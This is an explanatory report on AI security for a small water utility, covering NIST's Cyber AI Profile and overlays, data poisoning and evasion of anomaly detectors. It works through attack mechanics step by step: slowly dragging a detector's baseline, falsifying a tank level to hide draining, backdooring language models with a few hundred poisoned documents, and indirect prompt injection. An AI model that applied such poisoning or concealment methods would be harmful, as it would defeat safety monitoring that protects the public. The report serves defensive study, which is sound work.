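Most of A's traffic is easy to classify. The sensors' readings are automated, A's alarms to the control room come from an AI tool, and the vendor's updates are external. Once the utility has mapped this traffic, a connection from A's server to a PLC would stand out, because A never needs one. The authors also see value in tracking traffic around sources of datasets and around model registries, from which organisations download models, because this may reveal an attempted supply-chain attack. For A, this would mean watching the link to the vendor's update server.

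C is harder to classify. A technician's question is human traffic, but the answer comes from an AI tool on the provider's servers. The AI group covers only internal traffic, so C's answers end up in the external group with everything else from the internet. The utility could solve this by recording who or what started each flow and whether it crosses the edge of the utility's network.

To turn the map into a restriction, an engineer can look up the controls at the end of the row and apply them. AC-4, for example, covers enforcing rules about where information may flow. For A, the engineer could apply it as a firewall rule that lets A's server receive readings, send alarms and contact the vendor's update server, and blocks all other connections.

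This turns an outcome into something an engineer can install, but nothing in AC-4 is specific to AI. Megas and colleagues took the SP 800-53 references unchanged from NIST's existing list linking the CSF to those controls. The billing computer would therefore get the same six controls as A. NIST intends the overlays to adjust the controls for AI.

### The overlays for AI systems

NIST originally called this project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on October 20, 2026. The overlays are voluntary, so organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

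The project has five proposed use cases. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) assigned them to four planned volumes, which will accompany a general overview numbered IR 8605.

| Use case | Planned volume | Who or what it covers at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | Components A and B |
| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | Component C |
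| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | A's vendor, B's contractor and C's provider |
| Using a single AI agent | IR 8605D | Nothing at present |
| Using several AI agents together | IR 8605D | Nothing at present |

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an AI agent as a system that can make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision. B sends schedules to the PLCs without supervision, but otherwise it only forecasts demand and calculates pumping times, so predictive AI is the closer match.

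The January outline covers only predictive AI, and NIST built it around two scenarios. In one, a company screens job applications. In the other, a model analyses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, issues work orders automatically, and learns from the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The second scenario is close to A, which also looks for trouble in sensor readings. It is less useful for B, because a wrong schedule from B can leave a tank too low, whereas a wrong work order sends a technician to a healthy pump. Neither scenario has a model that sends instructions to equipment.

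NIST is developing the overlays in three steps. It first matches the attacks in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, to controls in SP 800-53, then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and finally tailors controls to the use case. The outline gives 11 controls as worked examples and names another 48 that NIST may include. Each worked example lists the stages of a model's life when the control applies, such as training or maintenance, and ends with codes for the relevant attacks. Those codes may change, because NIST (2026) released a draft of the taxonomy's new edition on November 9, with comments open until December 18.

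One assumption could make the overlay difficult for a small utility to use. NIST assumes that a failure of the AI system would have a moderate impact, and that the organisation has already implemented all of SP 800-53's standard controls for that level. A town with one computer specialist may have only some of them. If it applied the overlay alone, it might have a careful procedure for scanning A's model while all its operators shared one password. NIST plans to revisit the assumption in light of comments. The utility would also need to combine the resulting controls with NIST's separate overlay for operational technology (OT).

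### Tailoring one control for component A

Tailoring means adjusting a control to a particular setting. NIST can change the control's wording, suggest a value where the control leaves a blank, or add advice on how to apply it. For example, the outline provides both a value and advice for RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning.

In its base form, RA-5 requires an organisation to scan its systems and applications for known weaknesses, analyse the results, and fix genuine problems within a time the organisation sets. It also leaves a blank for how often to scan, which the utility might fill in with "every month" for its billing computer.

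For predictive AI, NIST suggests filling the blank with three occasions: when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline (the series of programs that prepares data and trains or runs the model), and at intervals the organisation chooses according to risk. This timing suits A better than a monthly scan, because if the vendor delivered a new version the day after a monthly scan, a weakness in it could go unnoticed for almost a month.

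NIST also advises organisations to adapt their scanning to parts that ordinary systems lack, such as machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change frequently, and model files. An ordinary scanner might check A's operating system thoroughly but not recognise the library that loads its model.

The utility then has to write its own version, which might read as follows:

- The computer specialist scans A's server before first use, within two days of every model update, and every three months.
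- Each scan covers the operating system, the machine-learning libraries and the model files.
- The vendor supplies a list of these parts with every update and fixes serious weaknesses within 30 days.

The utility chose these numbers itself. It also limits the scan to A's server, since scanning can disrupt an old PLC.

The control works for A just as it does for other software. Suppose the scan finds a published flaw in one of A's libraries that could let a specially prepared file run commands on the server. The utility can ask for a fix, install it and scan again to confirm that the flaw is gone.

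Suppose instead that somebody poisoned the vendor's training data so that A ignores one pattern of pressure changes. The scan would probably find nothing, because the libraries would be up to date and the model files would match those the vendor published. RA-5 scans can find known weaknesses in the software around the model, but they offer little evidence about what the model has learned.

Another control in the outline, SA-15(1), suits that problem better. It covers quality metrics in development, and NIST expects organisations to put a model into service only if it meets the metrics they have set. NIST assumes that the metrics will be the same whether the organisation trains the model or buys it. The utility could replay recordings of 20 past leaks and accept a new version of A only if it detects at least 18. This test would catch a general loss of accuracy, but it would miss the poisoning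 unless one of the 20 recordings contained the pattern that A ignores.

### Missed dates and requests for more detail

Neither project had produced an initial public draft by early December 2026. NIST's terms are confusing because the profile's "preliminary draft" was also open to public comment, but the "initial public draft" is the next stage. In December 2025, NIST planned to release the profile's initial public draft during 2026.

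The overlays are further behind. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it rescheduled the overview and the predictive AI volume for the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. It missed both dates. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the Cyber AI Profile, including those from a workshop in January 2026. Participants supported the profile but asked NIST not to make it too specific, because AI changes quickly. They also wanted illustrative use cases, such as OT security, and detailed resources to help smaller organisations put the guidance into practice. These requests are hard to satisfy in a single document, because guidance general enough to remain true for ten years will seldom tell a water operator what to do. *Workshop Summary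 Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, includes both the profile's stability over time and ideas for specific guidance among its main themes.

In *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, Jason Stanley agrees that NIST should keep its language technology-neutral, but argues that the profile also needs a narrow middle layer that translates broad outcomes into concrete expectations for the kinds of system teams use. For ID.AM-03, this layer might explain that a detector fed by sensors should have a one-way connection from the plant, and that a cloud assistant should have no connection to the plant at all. The overlays could provide part of this layer, but NIST has organised them by type of AI, so A and B will share a volume even though only B can start a pump.

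Smaller changes would also help the utility. Rasmussen's *Feedback*, a public comment on the draft, proposes labelling which entries are for organisations that develop AI and which are for those that only buy it, so the utility could skip much of the text. It also suggests merging the four guidance columns into one, which would have prevented the problem with C's inventory entry. NIST held three online sessions in April and May 2026 to discuss changes. The first session's agenda included the wording of the priorities and considerations, and the last session's included alternative formats (NIST, 2026).

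### Is AI security mostly ordinary security?

At a NIST workshop, Victoria Pillitteri of NIST called AI systems "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. If she is right, the utility needs few new controls. It should restrict who can access its AI components, keep their software up to date, log what they do, and isolate them from equipment they don't need to access.

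A good deal in the draft profile supports this view. Rasmussen counted 151 uses of "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" in it. In the row on inventories of suppliers' services, Megas and colleagues write that these inventories are important but that the methods do not change for AI. NIST similarly argues for the overlays on the grounds that organisations can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those for other software, and that many already use SP 800-53.

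The count of 151 needs careful interpretation, however. The three focus areas have 318 cells, and a few contain the phrase twice, so it appears in fewer than half of the cells. Many of the cells that contain it are under Thwart, where it means that ordinary practices help against attackers who use AI. Those cells don't show whether an AI system can be protected like other software.

The Secure column is more relevant. The phrase appears there in three of the seven asset management rows, and none of those three has priority 1. The three rows that do have priority 1 all contain advice specific to AI, on network traffic, the origin of data and data quality. Megas and colleagues did not think standard practices were enough for the most urgent work in this category.

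The overlay outline offers stronger support for Pillitteri's view. All 11 worked examples are existing SP 800-53 controls. NIST did not change their wording, but it suggested a value for one and added advice to all of them. Five of the 11 belong to the standard set for moderate-impact systems. The other six are in the catalogue, but an organisation that used only the standard set would not have them.

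The opposing view is that AI fails in ways these controls do not address. Megas and colleagues themselves describe AI's behaviour and vulnerabilities as more "contextual, dynamic, opaque, and harder to predict" than those of other computer systems. They add that some vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training data, which makes them hard to remove. An engineer can fix a mistake in a programmable logic controller's program by correcting the faulty line, but if an AI model has learned to ignore a certain pattern, there is no such line to correct. The vendor may have to retrain the model without knowing whether the new version will be better.

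The argument depends on whether the three properties that the overlays aim to protect, confidentiality, integrity and availability, are sufficient for AI. They are sufficient for many attacks. If an intruder edits the meter database to mislead B, that violates the integrity of the data, and ordinary access controls could have prevented it. People who think the three properties are sufficient can fairly argue that most data poisoning is a familiar problem with a new consequence.

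They apply less clearly to a different attack. Somebody could open a fire hydrant at three o'clock every morning for several months. The flow meters would record the water correctly, and B would learn to predict high demand at that hour. Nobody would have read, changed or blocked any data without permission. When the attacker stopped, B would schedule too much pumping until the contractor retrained it. Wasting a town's electricity this way would take a lot of effort, but the example shows that a model can learn the wrong pattern from accurate, well-protected data.

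C raises the same difficulty more practically. A supplier's manual that contains hidden instructions may be authentic and may arrive through an approved channel. An integrity check would confirm only that nobody had altered the manual since the supplier published it. In the outline, NIST recommends checking incoming data for commands, much as existing tools check for SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into an ordinary form field. The comparison is reasonable for A, because its inputs are numbers and a program can reject anything else. But C has to accept ordinary sentences, and malicious instructions are written that way too. The overlay for generative AI will therefore need a better safeguard than the one for predictive AI.

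Separating security from other kinds of failure could narrow the disagreement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* describes the responses of two industry groups. The Hacking Policy Council, which works on security research and vulnerability disclosure, asked NIST to distinguish cybersecurity risks from broader concerns such as bias and hallucinations (confident but false output). It argued that organisations find, confirm, fix and disclose the two in different ways. On this view, some of the problems that make AI seem so different are not security problems.

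The draft profile does not separate them consistently. Megas and colleagues exclude considerations beyond cybersecurity, yet their row on threats includes the unexpected output that a model may produce, even without an attacker, when its input is unlike its training data. Under the council's distinction, B's errors after the brewery opens would be a reliability problem for the contractor to fix. But since the operators could not at first tell those errors from the effects of poisoning, the distinction is more useful after an investigation than before one.

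The Cybersecurity Coalition stressed that updates, retraining and changes in how people use a system can all introduce new risks. This weakens the comparison with ordinary software, which also changes when somebody updates it but does not usually become less accurate because conditions around it have changed. NIST's overlay partly addresses this. Under CM-4, the control for analysing the impact of changes, NIST advises examining the effect on the model's behaviour, because a minor change in configuration can cause drift or reduce accuracy. An existing control can therefore cover a problem specific to AI, provided that somebody knows how to do the analysis.

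That condition also applies to SI-4(2), which covers automated monitoring. For ordinary systems, the utility can buy a product that monitors for suspicious network traffic. For predictive AI, NIST also wants automated methods to identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, but the outline does not name a method for doing this. The control is much harder to implement even though its wording is unchanged, so the number of controls NIST had to rewrite understates how much is new.

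Recent NIST publications offer support for both sides. *Discussion Essay Working Session 1 Cyber AI Profile* (2026), written for the April session, concluded from the comments that organisations need guidance that builds on existing practices while addressing the risks of AI. In its later report on AI incidents, NIST was more doubtful, warning that incident-response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk.

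Pillitteri's view is a good guide to what the utility should do first. Ordinary controls would block the easiest ways to tamper with A, B and C, and would also protect the PLCs, which matter more than any of them. But these controls cannot show that A detects leaks or that B forecasts correctly. The more a component can do without human approval, the more it needs separate tests of its behaviour.

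The finished overlays may show how far existing controls can be adapted to AI systems. NIST has asked reviewers whether it should add controls that are not in SP 800-53. If it added a control for testing a model's behaviour, with a method that a small operator could follow, NIST would be acknowledging a gap in the catalogue. If it only adds advice to the existing controls, the utility will still have to find out from A's vendor how to carry it out.

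## Data poisoning

A model learns its behaviour from its training data, so someone who can change the data can change the behaviour without touching the finished software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), the final March 2025 edition of the AI 100-2 taxonomy, defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning algorithm. NIST intends to update the taxonomy as new attacks and defences emerge, so some of the categories below may change.

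The training stage continues after a product goes on sale. Component B, the water utility's demand forecaster, is retrained every month, and Component A, the anomaly detector, may be retrained whenever the vendor prepares an update.

### Four kinds of poisoning

NIST separates the kinds of poisoning by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can reach.

| Kind | Attacker's goal | Access the attacker needs | Example at the utility |
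|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Make the model worse at almost everything, so that nobody can use it | Part of the training data | Random errors throughout the meter records ruin all of B's forecasts |
| Targeted poisoning | Change the output in a few chosen cases | Part of the training data | A misses a pressure drop at one pump station but works everywhere else |
| Backdoor poisoning | Change the output whenever a trigger is present | Part of the training data and, later, the model's input | A ignores any leak while the chlorine sensor reports exactly 0.77 milligrams per litre |
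| Model poisoning | Any of the above | The model itself, or the updates to it | An intruder at the vendor alters A's model file |

According to NIST, ordinary performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning, because accuracy drops everywhere. Targeted poisoning is much harder to defend against. If the attacker only wants A to miss one event at one pump station, A's overall accuracy might hardly change. Tests are even less likely to reveal a backdoor, since A would behave normally in every test that lacks the trigger. But to use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to both the training data and the sensor readings that will later contain the trigger.

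NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. It lists three documented targets. In 2016, users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make it misclassify the program. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could send them. B also keeps learning, but from the utility's own meters, so an attacker would first have to gain access to a meter, its connection or the database.

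### Poisoning, drift and a faulty sensor

An operator who suspects poisoning has to rule out two more common problems, drift and a miscalibrated sensor. Suppose A's records show the evening pressure at the edge of town falling from 60 pounds per square inch (psi) to 50 over three weeks. This could be drift, meaning the pressure really is lower than when the vendor trained A, because the town has grown and more households are drawing water. The sensor may instead be losing its calibration and reporting 50 when the real pressure is still 60. Or an attacker may be sending false readings. The database contains the same numbers in all three cases, and retraining on them would have the same effect on A.

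In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance for organisations that use AI, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). To tell drift from poisoning, it treats drift as the more likely cause of gradual changes and an attack as the more likely cause of abrupt, dramatic ones. The guidance is advisory, and the CISA alert that announced it, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

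The rule works against careless attackers, but it can fail in both directions. A careful attacker has good reason to change the data slowly, because sudden changes set off alarms. Sudden changes can also have innocent causes. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a measurement that switches from miles to kilometres, which would alter every reading at once. A sensor that breaks and reports zero also causes a sudden change.

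The utility could learn more by sending a technician to the site with a hand-held gauge. If the gauge also shows 50 psi, the pressure has really fallen, and the cause is new demand, a leak or somebody tampering with the pipes, as with the open hydrant in the previous section. If the gauge shows 60 psi, either the sensor is faulty or somebody is falsifying its readings. The technician can then check the calibration, the wiring and the login records of every device between the sensor and the database.

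Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against targeted attacks. The sensors usually share a location, level of protection and supplier, so an attacker who can reach one can often reach the others.

### How a moving baseline can follow an attacker

Many detectors adjust to gradual change automatically, and a small calculation shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose A keeps a baseline for the evening pressure, written b, and updates it each evening with the new reading, x:

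b(new) = 0.9b + 0.1x

Each new baseline is 90% old baseline and 10% new reading, so one unusual evening has little effect on it. The system sounds an alarm when a reading differs from the baseline by more than 5 psi.

The baseline starts at 60 psi. If the reading suddenly fell to 40, the 20 psi difference would set off the alarm. But an attacker who controls the sensor's connection and knows the rule can bring the reading down to 40 without triggering the alarm, by always reporting a value 5 psi below the current baseline. The first false reading is 55, and the baseline becomes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 55 = 59.5. The second is 54.5, and the baseline becomes 59. Each update lowers the baseline by a tenth of 5 psi, or 0.5 psi.

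After 40 evenings, the baseline has fallen from 60 psi to 40 without triggering an alarm. A now treats 40 psi as normal and would accept any reading down to 35. If the pressure at the edge of town really falls to 40, nobody will get a warning.

Many systems do not retrain on readings that raised an alarm. This does not help here, because none of the false readings raised an alarm. A tighter limit would slow the attacker down. With a limit of 2 psi, each update could move the baseline by only 0.2 psi, and the attack would take 100 evenings. The tighter limit would also cause more false alarms on days when demand is unusual.

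The attack may also be detected when it ends. If the sensor goes back to reporting a true 60 psi, the reading will be 20 psi above the baseline and the alarm will sound. Unlike a single baseline, a neural network can learn to accept both 40 and 60 psi as normal, which gives an attacker a better chance of hiding one event while the detector appears to work normally.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the baseline at 60. The first false reading, 55, would still pass, but the second, 54.5, would set off the alarm. However, a frozen baseline can cause false alarms when the season changes. Suppose garden watering lowers the true evening pressure by 0.1 psi a day for 70 days, from 60 to 53. The moving baseline stays within 1 psi of the true pressure, but the frozen baseline sets off the alarm every evening from the 51st day until demand falls in the autumn.

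Those false alarms can corrupt the detector. If the operators dismiss them and the vendor uses the dismissals as examples of what A should ignore, A may learn to ignore low pressure even when a burst pipe causes it. An attacker could do this on purpose by setting off harmless alarms until the operators stop investigating.

In the December 2025 preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues recommend analysing feedback from operations, such as frequent drift alerts or a high rate of human overrides, to improve AI defences. For A, somebody should find out why the operators dismissed an alarm before the vendor trains on the dismissal. They also recommend that organisations log a model's detection thresholds. If the utility logged the baseline too, a reviewer would see 40 consecutive changes of exactly 0.5 psi, which ordinary demand would not produce.

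### An experiment on a water-treatment detector

Kravchik and colleagues tested a more sophisticated version of this attack using recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings contain 51 measurements per second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal data and reconstruct them. It raises an alarm when it reconstructs new readings badly, because this means they differ from what it has learned.

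The researchers assumed that the operator regularly retrains the detector on recent readings that raised no alarm. Their attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when the operator retrains it. The PLC and the detector receive the same false readings. The attacker wants the retrained detector to accept one planned attack while raising no false alarms on normal data. For example, the attacker might report a nearly empty tank so that the PLC overfills it.

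The simpler of the two methods moves the false readings as far towards the planned attack as it can without triggering an alarm. It then retrains the detector and repeats, taking smaller steps whenever an alarm sounds.

They tried both methods on seven of the SWaT attacks, all of which falsify the level of a water tank. When the detector examined two readings at a time, the simpler method succeeded for all seven attacks, with 1 to 11 poisoning samples for each. When the detector examined 30 readings at a time, the simpler method succeeded for six and needed 5 to 39 samples. Each sample is a long stretch of false readings, and in many cases the attacker needed more poisoned data than the original training data.

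Kravchik and colleagues also tested three defences:

- **A lower alarm limit.** This made poisoning harder and caused several attempts to fail. On the SWaT recordings, the researchers could reduce the limit to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms.
- **Longer sequences of readings.** These also made poisoning harder. The cost was small: the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, fell from 0.846 to 0.824 at worst.
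- **Two detectors at once.** One examined short sequences and the other long ones, and either could raise the alarm. In the larger of two attacks on artificial data, the attacker needed 8 samples to deceive the short detector alone and 5 to deceive the long one alone, but 62 to deceive both.

The attack would probably be harder to carry out in a working plant. The researchers had no access to the SWaT testbed, so they simulated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation. They considered their methods too slow for poisoning in real time. A human operator might also notice a long attack, or natural changes in the plant might undo the poisoning. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that data are safe for retraining.

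NIST describes the attack by Kravchik and colleagues under availability poisoning, but NIST's own definition of targeted poisoning fits it better, because they wanted the detector to keep working normally except during one planned attack. The difference matters to an operator who uses the taxonomy to choose a defence, because the accuracy measures that usually reveal availability poisoning could easily miss an attack like this one.

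### Experiments on language models

Component C, the maintenance assistant, depends on a language model that its provider trained. Much of the training text for such models comes from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Researchers used to describe the threat by the percentage of training data an attacker has to control. If that percentage is 0.1%, the largest models should be the safest, because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most people could write.

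Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the larger ones received proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

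The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack.

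The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple, and teaching it to take a harmful action in a particular situation might take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive providers' safety training before release. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. C's provider may therefore remove some backdoors without knowing about them.

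Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

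The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for users with other names or no name, to the poisoned ones. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain it as a matter of contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the training process cannot separate their effects and tends to attribute the German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or any influence from German. This leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers describe the idea with a simplified formula:

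L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present. p and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones (q = 0), L stays at about 0.03.

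The effect also occurred in a small image classifier. The researchers trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". It then misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch as sevens. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

Neither team tested sensor data or demand forecasts, so these numbers do not apply to A or B, though the mechanism might. If all the poisoned readings in A's training data came from one pump station, clean readings from the other stations could help A associate the attacker's pattern with that station.

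### What each defence stops and misses

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed them. NSA and its partners recommend that organisations log the path of data through an AI system, sign every revision, and keep the history in a ledger that people can add to but not edit. They also recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anything in a file changes. A small utility could start by hashing B's meter records every night and storing the codes where ordinary accounts cannot alter them. It could then tell if somebody later inflated last month's demand figures.

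Hashes also counter a cheap attack on web data. Some public datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its contents. NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker can often gain enough control of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. If the curator records a hash of each file when compiling the list, developers can check their downloads against the hashes and discard any that don't match.

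Provenance checks do not help if the data were false from the start. In the pressure example, the attacker falsifies each reading before the utility records it, so the hash would prove only that nobody had changed the false reading after it was recorded.

Filtering, which removes suspicious data before training, can catch crude poisoning, such as a week of physically impossible flows. NIST reports that it works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Every false reading in the pressure example was within 5 psi of the baseline, and a filter strict enough to remove them all would also remove much of the normal variation that A needs to learn.

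Some filters check training examples individually. One that NIST describes excludes an example if adding it makes the model less accurate. Any such filter can miss a backdoor, because Clarke and colleagues found that data that seem harmless alone can create one in combination with clean data. B's contractor should therefore test a model trained on the complete dataset, not just on the new month's records, although this test will reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

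Robust training is meant to limit the influence of any poisoned data that gets through. One approach is to train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their answers. The contractor could train five forecasters, each on a different year of records, and use the middle forecast. If somebody had falsified one year, the other four forecasters would outvote the one trained on it. This would fail if the attacker had controlled a meter for all five years. Each forecaster would also have only a fifth of the data, which may be too little in a small town.

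When only a few examples are poisoned, NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data until it "outnumbers" the poison. Some of this data would be artificial variations of existing examples. The later experiments cast doubt on this advice, at least for language models. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made almost no difference. Clarke and colleagues found that it strengthened the backdoor when it closely resembled the poison, as artificial variations might.

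Clarke and colleagues found that dilution with clean data weakened the backdoor again once the poisoned examples had become very rare. But an organisation that does not know whether it has been attacked cannot know whether any poisoned examples in its data are rare enough for dilution to work.

Delaying retraining gives people time to discover an attack before the model learns from it. Suppose A updated its baseline only with readings at least 30 days old. The attacker would then have to falsify the pressure for about six months, instead of 40 days, to move the baseline by 20 psi. Somebody is more likely to visit the site with a gauge in that time, but if nobody discovers the attack, it will still eventually succeed. In summer, the delay would also widen the gap between the true pressure and the baseline to about 4 psi, close to the alarm limit.

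Trusted reference data are independently checked measurements that retraining cannot change. A technician could measure the normal evening pressure with a calibrated gauge, and the vendor could add a second rule to A that sounds an alarm if a reading is more than 10 psi from this reference, whatever the baseline is. With a reference of 60 psi, the slow attack would trigger the alarm on the twelfth evening, when the false reading reaches 49.5 psi, but the true summer pressure of 53 psi would not trigger it.

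This rule keeps most of the benefits of both the moving and the frozen baseline, but an attacker can still shift the readings by up to 10 psi, and the utility has to measure a new reference when the town changes. Anyone who can edit the reference can disable the protection, so the utility should restrict that access more tightly than access to the ordinary readings.

Old copies of a model are less reliable as a reference. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to keep earlier versions of models, and possibly of datasets, for recovery after an incident, but warn that these may have the same flaw. After the 40-day attack, a week-old copy of the baseline would still be 43.5 psi.

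Poisoning is hardest to detect in a finished model, because the utility has none of the training data to check. Researchers have built tools that examine trained models for signs of a backdoor, but NIST notes that most are designed for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers, and that one of the more general methods involves training thousands of extra models for comparison. NIST also cites a finding that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

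A town with one computer specialist cannot do this work and has to rely on evidence from the vendor. NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak assurance, because a vendor that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign. The utility would learn more by asking how the vendor collected A's training data, who could change them, and how the vendor tested for tampering.

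## Manipulated inputs to a working model

An attacker who cannot alter component A's training data or model file may still be able to choose the readings it receives. The model then gives the wrong answer while working as its vendor built it. The March 2025 edition of AI 100-2 covers two attacks of this kind. Evasion targets predictive models such as A, and indirect prompt injection targets generative models such as component C.

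NIST defines evasion as an attack that aims to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs changed, often only slightly, so that the model assigns them to a class the attacker has chosen. The attacker must be able to alter the data that a finished model receives, which the taxonomy calls testing data control. At the water utility, this could mean access to a sensor, a PLC or the link to the control room.

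Knowing more about the model also helps an attacker. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker may only be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Using them on A would be risky for the attacker, because any failed query could set off the alarm.

Indirect prompt injection requires resource control, meaning control over something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or document. The attacker does not need to use the assistant. According to NIST, the attack is possible because generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and the victim is often the person using the assistant.

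### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Suppose A is an autoencoder, like the detector that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned, and so reproduces unusual readings badly. For each of n sensors, A subtracts its reconstruction from the actual reading to get an error, d. It then averages the squares of these errors:

E = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

A reconstruction-based anomaly detector sounds an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked a detector of this type in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. The detector's designers had set the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors on normal training data fell below it. The detector averaged the error over several time steps so that a single noisy reading would not raise an alarm.

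False readings can hide a physical change. Suppose A reads 50 sensors and rescales each one so that its normal range runs from 0 to 1. A tank level of 5 metres becomes 1. On an ordinary day every reconstruction is off by 0.02, so E is 0.0004, below the threshold of 0.001.

Somebody now opens a drain valve that has no flow meter. A reconstructs the tank level as 4 metres, but the real level has dropped to 2.5. The 1.5-metre difference is 0.3 on A's scale, and the error from this one sensor raises E to about 0.0022, which sets off the alarm.

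An attacker who controls the level signal can falsely report 3.25 metres instead of the full 4. This halves the difference, E falls to about 0.0008, and A gives no alert while the tank drains.

One sensor was enough here because nothing else had measured the drained water. Physical laws usually make such a deception harder to keep up. In a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres, a drop of 1.5 metres is 150 cubic metres of water. A flow meter on the drain would contradict the false level, so the attacker would have to falsify the meter's reading too. Even without that meter, the pump must eventually replace the water. The treatment plant's own meter will then show that the plant sent out 150 cubic metres more than the town used, and an attacker who controls one pump station cannot change that meter.

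### Concealment experiments on two water systems

Erba's team used data from two water distribution systems. The first was a simulated network with 43 sensors, and its data covered a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The second was WADI, a physical testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where the team used data from 82 sensors covering 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks. In both systems, the attacker altered readings on their way from the PLCs to the control room. In the poisoning experiment, by contrast, the PLC also received the false readings.

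Erba and colleagues compared three attacks. In a replay attack, the attacker sends normal readings recorded on an earlier day. The white-box attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and adjusts one reading after another until the error falls below that threshold. The black-box attacker knows only the type of detector, and trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data to make abnormal readings look normal.

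The table gives the detector's recall, the share of moments during an attack that it correctly flagged. In the rows for one PLC, the attacker could read all the sensors but alter only those connected to that PLC.

| Concealment method | Sensors altered | Recall, simulated network | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | All | 0 | 0.07 |
| White-box | All | 0.14 | 0.07 |
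| Black-box | All | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay | One PLC | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box | One PLC | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | One PLC | 0.34 | 0.36 |

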